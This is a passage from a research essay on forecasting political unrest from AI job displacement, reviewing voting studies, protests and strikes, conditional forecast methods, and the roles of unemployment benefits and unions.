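Other researchers count job postings that mention AI skills. These counts show what employers actually want, but they measure demand for people who work with AI, not the risk to people AI might replace.

The fourth approach uses records of what people do with AI. Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, used Anthropic's data on its chatbot Claude. In these data, uses in which Claude completes a task with little human input count twice as much as uses in which a person works alongside it. This approach comes closest to measuring actual automation, but it covers only one company's users.

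A town with many insurance clerks would score high on task overlap but near zero on job postings unless its insurers were recruiting people with AI skills.

### American voters

In *The political geography of AI exposure*, Brookings researchers Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026) compared their measure of AI exposure with the 2024 presidential vote. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic, although Democrats won fewer than a fifth of all counties. The most exposed places include Manhattan, San Francisco and Silicon Valley. The gaps between states are modest, with exposure of 13% to 17% in places such as Massachusetts, New York and California, and 10% to 11% in places such as Mississippi and North Dakota. The researchers expect Democratic counties to have some of the most agitated voters of the AI era, but stress that they found a correlation, not an effect of AI on votes.

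Bloom and Makridis's results suggest that the Brookings map mostly shows where graduates live and work. They analyzed 34,749 survey responses from American workers in 2024 and 2025. Democrats were 4.8 percentage points more likely than Republicans to use AI at work at least a few times a week, but 57% of the Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans. After the researchers controlled for education, the gap fell to 0.8 points and was no longer statistically significant. With further controls for occupation, industry and personal characteristics, Democrats were 2.1 points less likely to use AI that often. Democrats also worked in more exposed occupations, but education and industry explained nearly all of that difference.

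Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, tried to measure whether AI changed votes. They compared 2,715 counties using this formula:

growth in AI demand = sum over all occupations of (change in the share of the county's postings for that occupation that ask for AI skills) × (occupation's share of county jobs in about 2009)

A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of job postings that are for AI jobs, or roughly one more per 1,000, raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote between 2020 and 2024 by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2.2 to 4.6). Democrats lost ground nationally in 2024, so in many counties the effect was a smaller loss rather than a gain.

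Antoniades and colleagues offer two explanations. First, AI hiring improved local economies, and voters rewarded the party in power. The effect was about five points in counties where Republicans had previously won more than 70% of the vote. In surveys, moderates in places with more AI hiring were less likely to be unemployed and more likely to approve of President Biden. Second, AI jobs attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic, to areas that already leaned that way. The two explanations imply different results in 2028, when Republicans will hold the White House. Voters who reward the party in power would help Republicans, while an influx of graduates would still help Democrats.

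There is reason to doubt the estimate because it relies on each county's own job postings, whereas the studies of Chinese imports used national import growth, which no single county controls. In a county that is booming for some other reason, employers may advertise more AI jobs and voters may view the party in power more favorably. The researchers control for many local characteristics and report that a check on 2016 to 2020, before AI had spread widely, supports their design. That is reassuring, but the check would not reveal a local boom that began after 2020.

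The results are also hard to reconcile. If a party gains 3.4 points in a two-party race, its lead should grow by about 6.8 points, yet the researchers report that the Democratic margin of victory grew by only 0.5 points. Both numbers could be correct if the researchers measured the margin differently, such as by counting it as zero wherever Democrats lost.

### European voters

*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Lall, 2026) found that Western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI were more likely to support the mainstream right and less likely to support the left, the populist right or redistribution. Lall argues that these workers expect AI to make them more productive and better paid, so they see less need for the government to redistribute income. Lall attributes their lower support for the populist right to its increasing support for welfare spending.

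In contrast, *How does AI automation impact workers' political behaviour?* found that exposure to AI, measured using patents, was associated with more support for the radical right across 26 European countries. The study suggests that exposed workers wrongly blame migration for their problems and lose trust in politics. This is plausible and resembles what researchers found for robots, but it is hard to establish whether these attitudes came before support for the radical right. People who already support the radical right tend to oppose immigration and distrust politicians, whatever their job.

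In *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, Inglese (2025) studied British students and graduates using a survey panel that ran from 2017 to 2024. The exposure measure combines each person's subject of study, the AI exposure of the jobs it leads to, and the change in vacancies for those jobs. Greater exposure was associated with slightly more support for redistribution, with the largest estimate below 0.03 points on a five-point scale. There was no clear effect on support for Reform UK, the country's main populist right party.

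### Why the results differ

| Who was studied | Measure of exposure | Political result |
|---|---|---|
| US counties | Job postings that ask for AI skills | Democrats gained |
| US counties | Use of Claude | Exposed counties more Democratic (correlation only) |
| Western European workers | Exposure of their occupation | Mainstream right gained; left and populist right lost |
| Workers in 26 European countries | Patents matched to tasks | Radical right gained |
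| British students and graduates | Exposure of their field of study | Slightly more support for redistribution; no change for Reform UK |

The findings conflict partly because the studies use different measures. Antoniades and colleagues studied places where AI was creating jobs and found that the party in power benefited. This does not contradict the finding that people turn to the radical right when technology threatens their work. Both could happen in the same country, or even the same city.

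Inglese provides a more direct test by applying three exposure indices to the same survey. In estimates that compare people before and after ChatGPT's release, exposure raised support for the Labour Party by one point with one index and had no clear effect with the other two. The index that produced the Labour result was also the only one with no sign of greater support for redistribution. Inglese tested 15 combinations of index and outcome this way, and two were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one on average, so these results are weak evidence of any effect.

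The 26-country study uses waves 8 to 10 of the European Social Survey, whose interviews took place between 2016 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The extra support for the radical right in those data therefore can't be a reaction to chatbots. It may reflect earlier software, or the kinds of people who hold AI-exposed jobs.

Differences in who holds exposed jobs could affect Lall's results as well. Many exposed workers are well-paid office staff, a group that has often favored the mainstream right and opposed redistribution, so their votes may reflect preferences they held before AI. Lall's experiments are more useful here because the researcher decides which respondents receive which information, regardless of their careers.

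Education and place of work therefore explain most of the geographic pattern in the United States. The American and European results need not conflict, because the studies used different measures. It is less clear why the two European studies disagree about the populist right. Scoring the same respondents with both studies' measures would be the simplest way to find out.

These studies mostly describe people who still have jobs, which is the larger problem for a forecaster. If Lall is correct, exposed workers support the mainstream right because they expect to gain from AI. Their politics could change quickly if they started losing work, so more exposure may not keep producing the same votes. None of the studies measured strikes, protests or riots.

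### Fear of replacement

In one American survey, seven in ten people thought AI would make it harder to find work. But in Bloom and Makridis's data, only about one worker in seven thought technology was likely to eliminate their own job within five years. Many Americans therefore seem to worry about the job market without expecting to be replaced themselves.

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (*PNAS*, 2026) analyzed survey data on 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Respondents tended to think that AI replaces jobs rather than creates them, and those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. To test whether this belief caused the differences, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and repeated it with 1,200 in the United States. Participants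 who saw AI described as replacing labor reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with future AI developments than those who saw it described as creating labor.

The experiments are good evidence that the way AI's effect on jobs is described can change people's attitudes, at least briefly. But they compared a gloomy description with a hopeful one, so they do not show whether the gloomy one lowered trust or the hopeful one raised it. Participants also reported attitudes and intentions, not actions. Someone briefly discouraged by reading about job losses might still join a march after losing a job. If the attitudes do carry over into behavior, they point toward withdrawal from politics, as González-Rostani found for robots, rather than unrest.

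*What is Work For?* reports a survey of workers in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India. Those who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the system was "rigged". The difference was largest among those who value their work for its purpose, community or status rather than mainly for its pay. If displacement has the same effect, unemployment benefits might protect people's incomes without restoring their trust. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who think the system is rigged may expect AI to be used against them.

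### Protests, strikes and attacks

Opposition to AI was easy to find in 2026, but much of it was not about jobs. In the Futurism article *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis*, Wilkins describes widespread anger at data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Residents who oppose a data center commonly worry about electricity bills, water, noise and not being consulted, and they can have all these concerns without fearing for their jobs.

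Wilkins quotes Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, who argues that AI creates "the structural conditions historically associated with the onset of political violence". The grievances Wilkins takes from this work are data centers imposed on small towns, surveillance by private security firms, and government handouts to technology companies, but not job loss. Veilleux-Lepage also expects that as executives hire more guards, attackers will instead target researchers, power substations or local officials who approved a data center. This is a reasonable warning about where violence might occur, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely violence is.

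In at least one serious attack so far, a 20-year-old firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Wilkins mentions the attack in an article about unemployment but reports no motive, so it would be wrong to count it as violence over lost jobs. It was also the act of one person, while unrest as defined here is collective.

Some opposition comes from the workplace. Wilkins reports that a surprising number of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI. Sabotage in a survey may mean no more than ignoring a tool or feeding it bad data, which is much milder than smashing threshing machines. Workers also usually do it alone and in secret, so no dataset of protests or riots would record it.

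Unions have meanwhile fought over automation. In October 2024, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days over pay and automated port equipment. Video game performers struck from July 2024 until the summer of 2025, mainly over the use of AI to copy their voices and movements. Both groups still had jobs and were trying to prevent displacement, and both disputes ended in contracts. Forecasters may therefore see strikes before job losses appear in the data, mostly in industries with strong unions. Junior analysts and programmers, who seldom belong to unions, are less likely to strike.

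A count of "AI protests" would mix all these grievances. Comparing where protests happen could help separate them, because AI exposure is highest in large cities, while companies have put many data centers in small towns. Protests that cluster around proposed data center sites probably have little to do with displacement. If protests rose in Manhattan and San Francisco after hiring fell there, that would be better evidence that lost work was the cause, especially if cities with similar politics but less exposure had no similar rise.

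## Building a conditional forecast and testing it

A conditional forecast of unrest over AI has two parts: how much displacement a given level of AI progress would cause, and how likely unrest would be at each level of displacement. Economists and forecasters have estimated the first, but there is almost no evidence from rich democracies on the second.

### The formula

The two parts combine like this:

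P(unrest | AI path) = sum over displacement levels of P(unrest | displacement level, AI path) × P(displacement level | AI path)

The vertical bar means "given". An AI path describes how capable AI becomes and how fast, such as the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios that Karger and colleagues used. The path appears in both terms because AI could also cause unrest in ways other than job loss, such as through surveillance, and because losing the same number of jobs in two years may have a different effect from losing them in twenty.

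In the illustration below, unrest means at least one event in a year in the IMF's newspaper-based index. The 12% is roughly that index's base rate across all countries, and the other inputs are invented. The chance of unrest at each level of displacement is the same on both paths, to keep the example short.

| Workers displaced | Chance of unrest | Chance of this level, slow path | Chance of this level, rapid path |
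|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 12% | 90% | 50% |
| 2% to 8% | 18% | 9% | 35% |
| Over 8% | 36% | 1% | 15% |
| **Overall chance of unrest** | | **12.8%** | **17.7%** |

On the rapid path, the sum is 0.50 × 12% + 0.35 × 18% + 0.15 × 36% = 17.7%, about five points more than on the slow path. This gap depends heavily on the third row, which has the least evidence. If the chance of unrest in that row were 72% instead of 36%, the gap would double to about ten points.

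The survey by Karger and colleagues is the best source for the chance of each displacement level. If AI progress is slow, the median economist expects 61.5% of American adults to be working or looking for work at the start of 2030, with unemployment at 5%. If progress is rapid, the figures are 59.3% and 6%. These figures imply that about 58.4% of adults would have a job if progress is slow and 55.7% if it is rapid, a gap of roughly seven million people. Combining medians like this is crude, and the economists were very unsure. In the rapid scenario, the 10th and 90th percentiles of their pooled forecasts are 53% and 64% of adults in the labor force, and the higher figure is above today's rate.

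Metaculus' more recent *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* (2026) collects predictions of American employment from members of a public forecasting site. On December 5, 2026, their median forecast for 2035 was 2.2% below the 2025 level, with a one-in-four chance of a fall of at least 11.3%. They think a sudden collapse is unlikely. Eleven Metaculus forecasters gave a 6% chance that employment in finance and professional services will drop by more than 1% in any single month before 2030.

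There is much less evidence for the chance of unrest at each level. Base rates can fill the first row of the table. For the second row, the studies of threshing machines and of China's export slowdown measured riots and strikes, but among workers who could not vote out their government. The voting studies cover democracies but did not measure unrest. There is no evidence to fill the third row.

One practical advantage of a conditional forecast is that it doesn't go out of date each time expectations about AI change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in a survey begun in April 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. By the end of the year, the best models often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so 2030 already looks late. That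 changes the probability of the rapid path, but not the chance of unrest if that path occurs.

### Observed displacement and caused displacement

The chance of unrest when we observe job displacement can differ from the chance when AI causes it. Suppose half of the countries that lose 5% of their jobs are also in a financial crisis and have a 30% chance of unrest, while the rest are not in a crisis and have a 15% chance. Someone who knows only that a country lost 5% of its jobs should forecast a 22.5% chance of unrest. But if AI eliminated those jobs in a growing economy with no financial crisis, the forecast should be 15%.

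Statisticians write the second kind of question as P(unrest | do(displacement)), where "do" means that something outside the system sets the level of displacement. A government deciding whether to slow AI adoption needs this kind of forecast, while a bank deciding how much cash to keep in its branches can use the first kind.

Existing forecasts mix AI's effects with those of other causes. Karger and colleagues warn that worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways, so the gap between their scenarios does not isolate the effect of AI. Metaculus tries to separate AI from other causes by asking for employment forecasts under particular conditions. The median forecast for employment in 2035 is 2.2% below the 2025 level overall, 1.2% below it if the economy keeps growing, and 0.7% above it if AI's scores on standard tests stop improving. These answers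 suggest that forecasters attribute most of the expected decline to AI and some of it to recessions. But different people answered each question, which may explain part of the difference between the forecasts.

### Scaling up a voting effect

The simplest way to forecast the effect of a large shock is to multiply the effect of a small one. For example, Colantone and Stanig estimate that in European regions where Chinese imports grew by an extra €50 per worker, the radical right won about 0.7 percentage points more of the vote, from an average of 5%. Applying this estimate to AI is only illustrative, since nobody knows how many jobs lost to AI would equal €50 of imports per worker.

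The table scales this up in two ways. For every €50, the first adds 0.7 points and the second multiplies the odds of a radical-right vote by about 1.15.

| Size of shock | Gain if each €50 adds the same | Gain if each €50 multiplies the odds | Inside the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × (€50) | 0.7 points | 0.7 points | Yes |
| 3 × (€150) | 2.1 points | 2.4 points | At the edge |
| 10 × (€500) | 7.0 points | 12.4 points | No |

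The €50 is the gap between regions at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure. If exposure follows a bell curve, three times that gap is about the distance from the 2nd percentile to the 98th, so few regions are that far apart, and no two would differ by ten times the gap.

Within the range of the data, the two methods give almost the same answer, so a researcher could not tell which was right. At ten times the shock, one gives nearly twice the gain of the other. Sampling error adds more uncertainty, since the published confidence interval of 0.2 to 1.2 points becomes 2 to 12 points under the first method alone. The true response could also level off if only a limited number of voters would ever consider a radical party, or speed up once such a party looked able to win. All of these figures measure votes rather than strikes or riots.

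### Multiplying uncertain steps

Errors also grow when a forecast multiplies several uncertain steps. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how many times people will turn out to protest over AI job losses in a year and can estimate each step only to within a factor of three. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Step | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers displaced | 1 million | 3 million | 9 million |
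| Share who protest | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Protests each attends | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| **Total attendances** | **10,000** | **270,000** | **7.3 million** |

If all three guesses are off by a factor of 3 in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If the errors are independent, an overestimate at one step will often partly cancel an underestimate at another. The combined factor is then 3 raised to the power √3, or about 6.7, which gives a range from 40,000 to 1.8 million.

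The truth probably lies between the two, because some errors would be correlated. If AI spreads faster than expected, it could displace more workers and leave them less time to find other jobs, which might make them more likely to protest. A forecaster who is pessimistic about one step may also be pessimistic about the rest.

An error factor of three per step is not especially pessimistic. Using an instrumental variable more than tripled Colantone and Stanig's estimate, and it raised the estimate for the English riots of 1830 at least 16-fold. Three is also a small number of steps. With six, the combined error factor would be about 15 if the errors were independent and 729 if they all ran in the same direction.

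### Regional differences and national totals

Studies of imports and robots mostly compare places, but a government wants to know about the whole country. Economists call the gap between the two the "missing intercept" problem. Suppose a country has two regions of equal size:

| | Jobs lost | Rise in populist vote |
|---|---|---|
| Region A | 10% | 6.0 points |
| Region B | 2% | 3.0 points |
| **National average** | **6%** | **4.5 points** |

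Region A lost eight points more of its jobs than Region B, and its populist vote rose by three points more, which is 0.375 points of extra vote for each extra point of jobs lost. Multiplying that by the national loss of 6% gives a predicted rise of 2.25 points, half the actual rise. The other 2.25 points are the intercept, the part of the rise that both regions shared. Comparing regions can't show whether this part came from voters in Region B watching the news about Region A, in which case the job losses caused it, or from something else, such as an unrelated corruption scandal. The shared part could also be negative, for example if the government responded with generous benefits everywhere.

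Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) describes an economic version of this problem. If laid-off factory workers compete for service jobs, they push down wages in services too. A study that uses service workers as its unaffected comparison group will then understate the damage from the layoffs.

Even well-known figures depend on ignoring this problem. *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides on the economist Benjamin Moll's website, gives the example of the claim that Chinese imports explain a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment. Researchers reached that figure by scaling up a difference between regions, which is valid only under strong assumptions.

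The problem may be worse for AI than for imports. Exposure to AI varies only modestly between American states, and people everywhere read the same stories about chatbots replacing workers, so most of the political response could be in the intercept. Economists can sometimes show that a regional estimate is an upper or lower limit on the national effect, or combine it with national data over time. The second method isn't possible yet for AI displacement, which has no national history.

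### Other countries, eras and workers

An effect measured in one setting may not hold in another. One possible correction is to estimate the effect separately for each type of worker, then weight those estimates by each type's share of the people losing jobs. Suppose a shock raises the populist vote by four points among people without a degree and has no effect on graduates. If 80% of the people it hits have no degree, the average effect is 3.2 points. If AI hits a group in which only 30% have no degree, the predicted average effect is 1.2 points.

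This works only if the figure for graduates comes from graduates who lost work in similar numbers. Many graduates in the China and robot studies benefited, so their calm is weak evidence of how they would react to losing work.

The political effect of an economic shock also depends on the political setting. Autor and colleagues cite a study by James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall, which found that import competition made members of Congress more likely to support protectionist trade bills. The effect was about twice as large in districts where the last election had been close as in safe ones.

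Effects can also change over time, as Bowlsby and colleagues found for the drivers of instability. An estimate based on data from 2000 to 2016 might not apply in 2030, even if AI displaced the same kinds of workers.

### Reactions to policies and forecasts

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a relationship measured under one policy may not hold when the policy changes, because people adjust their behavior. An estimate of how job losses affect protest therefore also depends on the benefits, policing and labor laws in place at the time.

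One of the policies in the survey by Karger and colleagues would pay workers displaced by automation 75% of their old salary for up to 18 months. If Congress passed it, past data on unemployed Americans, most of whom received far less, would be a poor guide to how many would protest. Many respondents thought rapid AI progress would make such policies more likely, but several economists doubted that labor-market programs could keep pace. A forecaster quoted by Metaculus named the policy response and how quickly workers adjust as the main uncertainties, and another thought a backlash might pause or slow AI.

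A partial solution is to make policy part of the condition. A forecaster could give one probability for 8% displacement with current benefits and another for the same displacement with more generous benefits. This makes the policy assumption explicit, but past data will rarely contain the new policy.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a government announced a 40% chance of riots within two years, it might raise benefits and prevent the riots, making a useful forecast look wrong. Or unions might take the announcement as a sign that others were ready to act, and organize sooner.

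### Conflict forecasts for climate scenarios

Researchers have made conditional forecasts of conflict before, using scenarios from climate science. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are five storylines about how population, education and income could develop over this century. *Forecasting Civil Conflict along the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Hegre, Buhaug and colleagues, 2016) estimated how such factors had affected civil conflict from 1960 to 2013, then simulated each country's risk from 2014 to 2100 along each pathway.

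Conflict declined most in the pathways with high investment in broad social development. Reducing poverty and improving education in poor countries reduced conflict much more than raising incomes in rich countries. The sustainability pathway, which poses the smallest climate challenge, was as peaceful as one with conventional development.

This is a good way to set up an AI forecast because the condition is explicit and each reader can decide how likely each pathway is. But the existing conflict model uses prosperity as a predictor of peace, so it would forecast peace for an AI pathway with high growth and few jobs. The pathways also don't differ in how many people have work, so a researcher would have to add employment as a variable and then find historical data on its effect.

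In *Projecting armed conflict risk in Africa towards 2050 along the SSP-RCP scenarios*, Hoch, de Bruin and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to project conflict risk within African countries along three of the pathways. They report that the results fit the storylines. Checking this fit is useful for finding mistakes, but a good fit isn't evidence that the projections are accurate, because a model that links prosperity with peace will predict peace in any prosperous storyline.

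Conflict also affects the pathways themselves. In *The 'conflict trap' reduces economic growth in the shared socioeconomic pathways*, Petrova, Olafsdottir and colleagues (2023) simulated conflict and growth together and concluded that the standard income projections are too optimistic because they ignore the damage from war. The correction was largest in the more pessimistic pathways, where the researchers expected the most conflict. An AI forecast needs the same kind of feedback, because unrest could slow both growth and AI adoption. Some respondents to Karger's survey mentioned that societal unrest could reduce output under rapid progress.

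### Expert and public forecasts

Several groups asked about related risks in 2025 and 2026, but none asked how likely unrest would be at a given level of displacement. The Metaculus hub covers jobs, wages, hours and degrees, but has no question about protest or political violence.

The closest expert forecast is about democracy. In a survey in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are authoritarian now. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them if AI progress is rapid. Overall, the median expert expected the number to stay about the same. The institute's summary gives no matching probability for slow progress, so it doesn't show how much rapid progress adds to the risk. Experts who expected more authoritarian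 states mostly pointed to better tools for surveillance, censorship and repression, not to lost jobs.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged "inequality & unemployment" to be one of five risks with a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, even assuming practical mitigation. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the panel had 272 members, and a catastrophe meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.3% of annual US output, so an ordinary recession could meet that definition without any protests.

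Questions on betting sites come closer to the right one, but few people bet on them. On the play-money site Manifold, 23 traders gave a 71% chance to *Major protest against automation/AI dev. by 2028*, which requires more than 500,000 demonstrators, or a crowd that is massive for a country's size. Nine traders gave 19% to *Will a protest attracting 100,000 participants against AGI development occur before 2030*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) The protests have different targets, but it is still odd that the larger one, with an earlier deadline, is rated nearly four times as likely. Both prices date from 2025, and with so few traders, neither is strong evidence.

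Public opinion is also a weak substitute. The Independent's *Majority of UK fears AI will cause widespread unemployment and civil unrest* (2026) reports a King's College London survey of 2,000 people. Over half expected widespread unemployment, but just over a fifth feared that rapid job losses could trigger unrest, so the headline's "majority" applies only to unemployment.

AI systems may eventually help with conditional forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, but he lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges.

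### Could anyone have predicted 2016?

One way to test this approach is to apply it to a past shock whose results are known, such as the growth of China's exports after 2000. A forecaster would use only data up to 2000, plus the export growth that followed, and compare the forecast with what happened. Nobody seems to have run this test in full, but existing evidence suggests the likely result.

In 2016, the PITF model would have rated the United States very safe because it was a full democracy. That was correct by the task force's definition, since no civil war or regime change began there that year. But the model would have given no forecast of Donald Trump's election or the Brexit vote.

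To predict votes, the forecaster could have used research going back to 1978, which Autor and colleagues cite, showing that voters punish incumbents for economic downturns. That pattern fits the 2016 swing in exposed places but not the 2008 swing.

It would have been harder to predict which party would gain. Republicans had supported free trade since the 1950s, so a forecaster who expected displaced workers to want protection from imports would probably have picked the Democrats. Another reasonable guess was an outsider like Ross Perot, who had won 19% of the vote in 1992 while opposing a trade deal with Mexico. The forecaster might well have predicted a revolt against free trade, but probably wouldn't have expected it to take over the Republican Party.

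A forecaster who scaled even a correct regional estimate up to the whole country would have got the direction of the national vote change wrong. Exposure to Chinese imports moved counties toward the Republican candidate between 2000 and 2016. But Trump won because of how his votes were distributed across states, with a slightly smaller share of the two-party vote (48.9%) than George W. Bush had in 2000 (49.7%).

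This test is also lenient, because the forecaster already knows which shock to study. In 2000, the internet, the euro and aging populations all looked like plausible causes of political change. A stricter test would set the forecasting rule in advance, apply it to several shocks in every rich democracy, and count the failures as well as the successes.

Using an AI system for the test would not solve the problem of hindsight, because recent training text would include the winner of the 2016 election. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a related reason to distrust claims that AI beats top human forecasters. Many of these claims rest on past questions, and the researchers making them often admit that information about the answers leaked in.

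Forecasts published in advance avoid this. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote one such scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. According to *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), the scenario's technical predictions held up, while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. This is only one scenario, but it suggests that skill at forecasting AI does not carry over to forecasting the political response.

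### Scoring a forecast whose condition may never occur

A forecaster should first replace a vague condition like "mass displacement" with one that anyone can check later, such as "American employment is at least 5% below its 2025 level in December 2030, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics." Meeting that condition wouldn't establish that AI caused the decline.

Conditions about AI itself are harder to check. Karger and colleagues asked respondents which scenario a panel of experts would say best matched reality, and the panel could be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected to how it presented the answers to a question of this type.

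If the condition is met, scoring the forecast is simple. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower is better. A 6% forecast of an onset of instability scores 0.0036 if none occurs and 0.88 if one does. If the condition is not met, the usual practice is to cancel the question. If mass displacement has a 30% chance of happening, there is therefore a 70% chance that the 6% forecast will never be tested.

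Even when the condition is met, part of the forecast remains untested. Suppose the forecaster gave a 6% chance of unrest with displacement and a 2% chance without it. A country cannot go through the same years both ways, so no single result can confirm the four-point difference.

The best remedy is to make forecasts for many places and smaller shocks, so that some of the conditions are met. A forecaster could predict strikes and protests in every American state for job losses of 1%, 3% and 5%. But testing forecasts of rare outcomes takes many cases. If 50 places met the condition, we would expect three onsets at a rate of 6% and one at a rate of 2%. There would be a 19% chance of seeing at most one onset if the true rate were 6%, and an 8% chance of seeing three or more if it were 2%. These figures assume that the places are independent, which neighboring states are not. Strikes and protests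 are more common than civil wars, so forecasts about them would be much quicker to test.

Forecasters can also test each step separately. Within a year or two, they could score predictions of how many firms adopt AI, how many jobs disappear in exposed occupations, and how many working days are lost to strikes. If a forecaster gets these badly wrong, there is little reason to trust their predictions about riots.

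Finally, anyone can check today whether a set of forecasts is consistent. The overall forecast must equal the average of the conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition. Karger and colleagues applied this kind of check to the full range of outcomes that each economist considered possible. Depending on the question, 11% to 21% of the economists gave an overall range too narrow to be consistent with their forecast under rapid AI progress and the probability they assigned to that scenario.

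## What the models leave out

Two countries that lose the same share of jobs may react very differently, so a consistent forecast can still be wrong about a particular country. The models described so far include little about how governments treat people who lose work, whether unions organize them, which parties seek their votes, or how AI directly affects politics. AI displacement may also differ from every shock in the historical data.

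### Compensation

Unemployment benefits could lower the risk of unrest by making job loss less damaging, but the best evidence is about populist voting rather than unrest. *Compensation, austerity and populism* (2026), by the political scientists Chase Foster and Jeffry Frieden, covers 134 national elections in 16 Western European countries between 1990 and 2021. According to King's College London's *Could better welfare support curb rise of populism?* (2026), populist parties won a smaller share of the vote where governments spent more on unemployment insurance and on helping people back into work. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for unemployment, economic performance, immigration and industrial decline. Cuts to unemployment protection were associated with more populist voting, especially among current or former union members and people who had been out of work for long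 periods.

An earlier draft, Foster and Frieden's *Compensation, Austerity, and Populism*, gives an idea of how large the difference is, though it used older data (189 elections up to 2017, including European Parliament elections). Where spending on labor-market programs was one standard deviation higher, the predicted populist share was 7.2% instead of 10.5%. In a separate analysis of survey data, a voter's chance of supporting a populist party was 13% at average spending and 7% where spending was 25% above average.

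The survey estimate looks too large to be the effect of the spending alone. These countries spent an average of 2.3% of GDP on labor-market programs, so 25% more is about 0.6% of GDP, a very small increase to nearly halve the populist vote. Foster and Frieden make no strong causal claim. They did find a similar pattern when they compared each country only with its own past, which rules out lasting differences between countries, such as political culture. But a government that cuts benefits in a debt crisis is often also raising taxes and losing voters' trust, and any of these could help populists.

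A less encouraging result may be more relevant to AI. Foster and Frieden cite a 2019 study by Jane Gingrich that found that compensating workers who faced automation had weak or inconsistent effects and might even strengthen the far right.

The type of spending seems to matter too. In the draft, cash for the unemployed was linked to less populist voting, but training, job placement and hiring subsidies were not, even though retraining was the policy that most economists supported in the survey by Karger and colleagues. However, *Left to right*, a study of Western democracies, found that people with insecure jobs were more likely to support the radical right where the law protected secure workers more strongly, and that spending on training and similar programs partly offset this. A law that made it hard to fire accountants could therefore shift the anger to graduates whom firms no longer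 hire.

Evidence on unrest itself comes from studies of budget cuts. According to *Austerity erodes the governments that impose it*, by heimbergecon and Matzner, austerity makes anti-government demonstrations 7.5 percentage points more likely in the short term and general strikes 7.8 points more likely. A review article, *Austerity and Populism* (2026), concludes that austerity also pushes economically vulnerable voters toward non-mainstream parties. These findings don't show that higher benefits would prevent protest, since people may react more strongly to losing support than to never having had it. But they do suggest a second way AI could lead to unrest. If displaced workers pay less tax and the government cuts spending in response, people who still have jobs could protest against the cuts.

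Compensation is probably the easiest missing factor to add to a model, because the OECD publishes spending figures going back to the early 1990s. The model would have to let benefits change the effect of displacement. Suppose losing 5% of jobs raises the chance of unrest by two percentage points in countries with generous benefits and by ten in countries without them. A model that estimates a single effect for both groups might put it at six points, which is too high for the first group and too low for the second.

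The data also contain few examples of very generous benefits. In 2001, a single person in the European Union who had earned average pay received about 43% of their old earnings after 18 months out of work. By 2018, that had fallen to 31%. A program that paid 75%, like the one in Karger's survey, would be far above both figures.

### Unions

Strong unions probably lead to more strikes, since unions organize them. But strong unions may also make violence less likely, because they have leaders who can negotiate and tell members to go back to work. If AI weakened unions, a country might have fewer strikes, but its protests might be less orderly. The Yellow Vests, for example, had no recognized leaders, so the French government had nobody to bargain with.

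*Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) tests whether robots weakened unions in 15 Western European countries between 2002 and 2018. Few of these countries publish regional membership figures, so the paper combines survey estimates of how likely each type of person was to belong to a union with census data on how many people of each type lived in each region. Union density, the share of workers who are members, fell in regions with more exposure to robots.

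A one-standard-deviation rise in robot exposure lowered union density by about 0.18 percentage points, or half of what these countries lost in an average year. The drop sounds larger when expressed as 34.4% of a standard deviation in union density. That standard deviation is only about half a percentage point because it leaves out lasting differences between regions and each country's overall trend.

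Union density fell because employment shifted from heavily unionized factories to industries such as logistics, where workers are harder to organize. It showed no clear decline within industries. AI's effect on unions may therefore depend on which workers it displaces. Replacing bank clerks in a country where most are union members would lower density, while replacing American programmers would hardly change it.

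Agnolin and colleagues suggest that union decline may help explain why workers who lose from automation turn to the radical right, but their figures only modestly support this. Among regions voting in the same election, each extra point of union density was associated with a radical-right vote about 0.1 points lower, so a 0.18-point drop in density would add roughly 0.02 points to that vote. The earlier working paper by Anelli and colleagues found that a slightly larger rise in robots added 1.8 points. But a union's influence on a town may take decades to fade, so this calculation could understate the importance of union decline.

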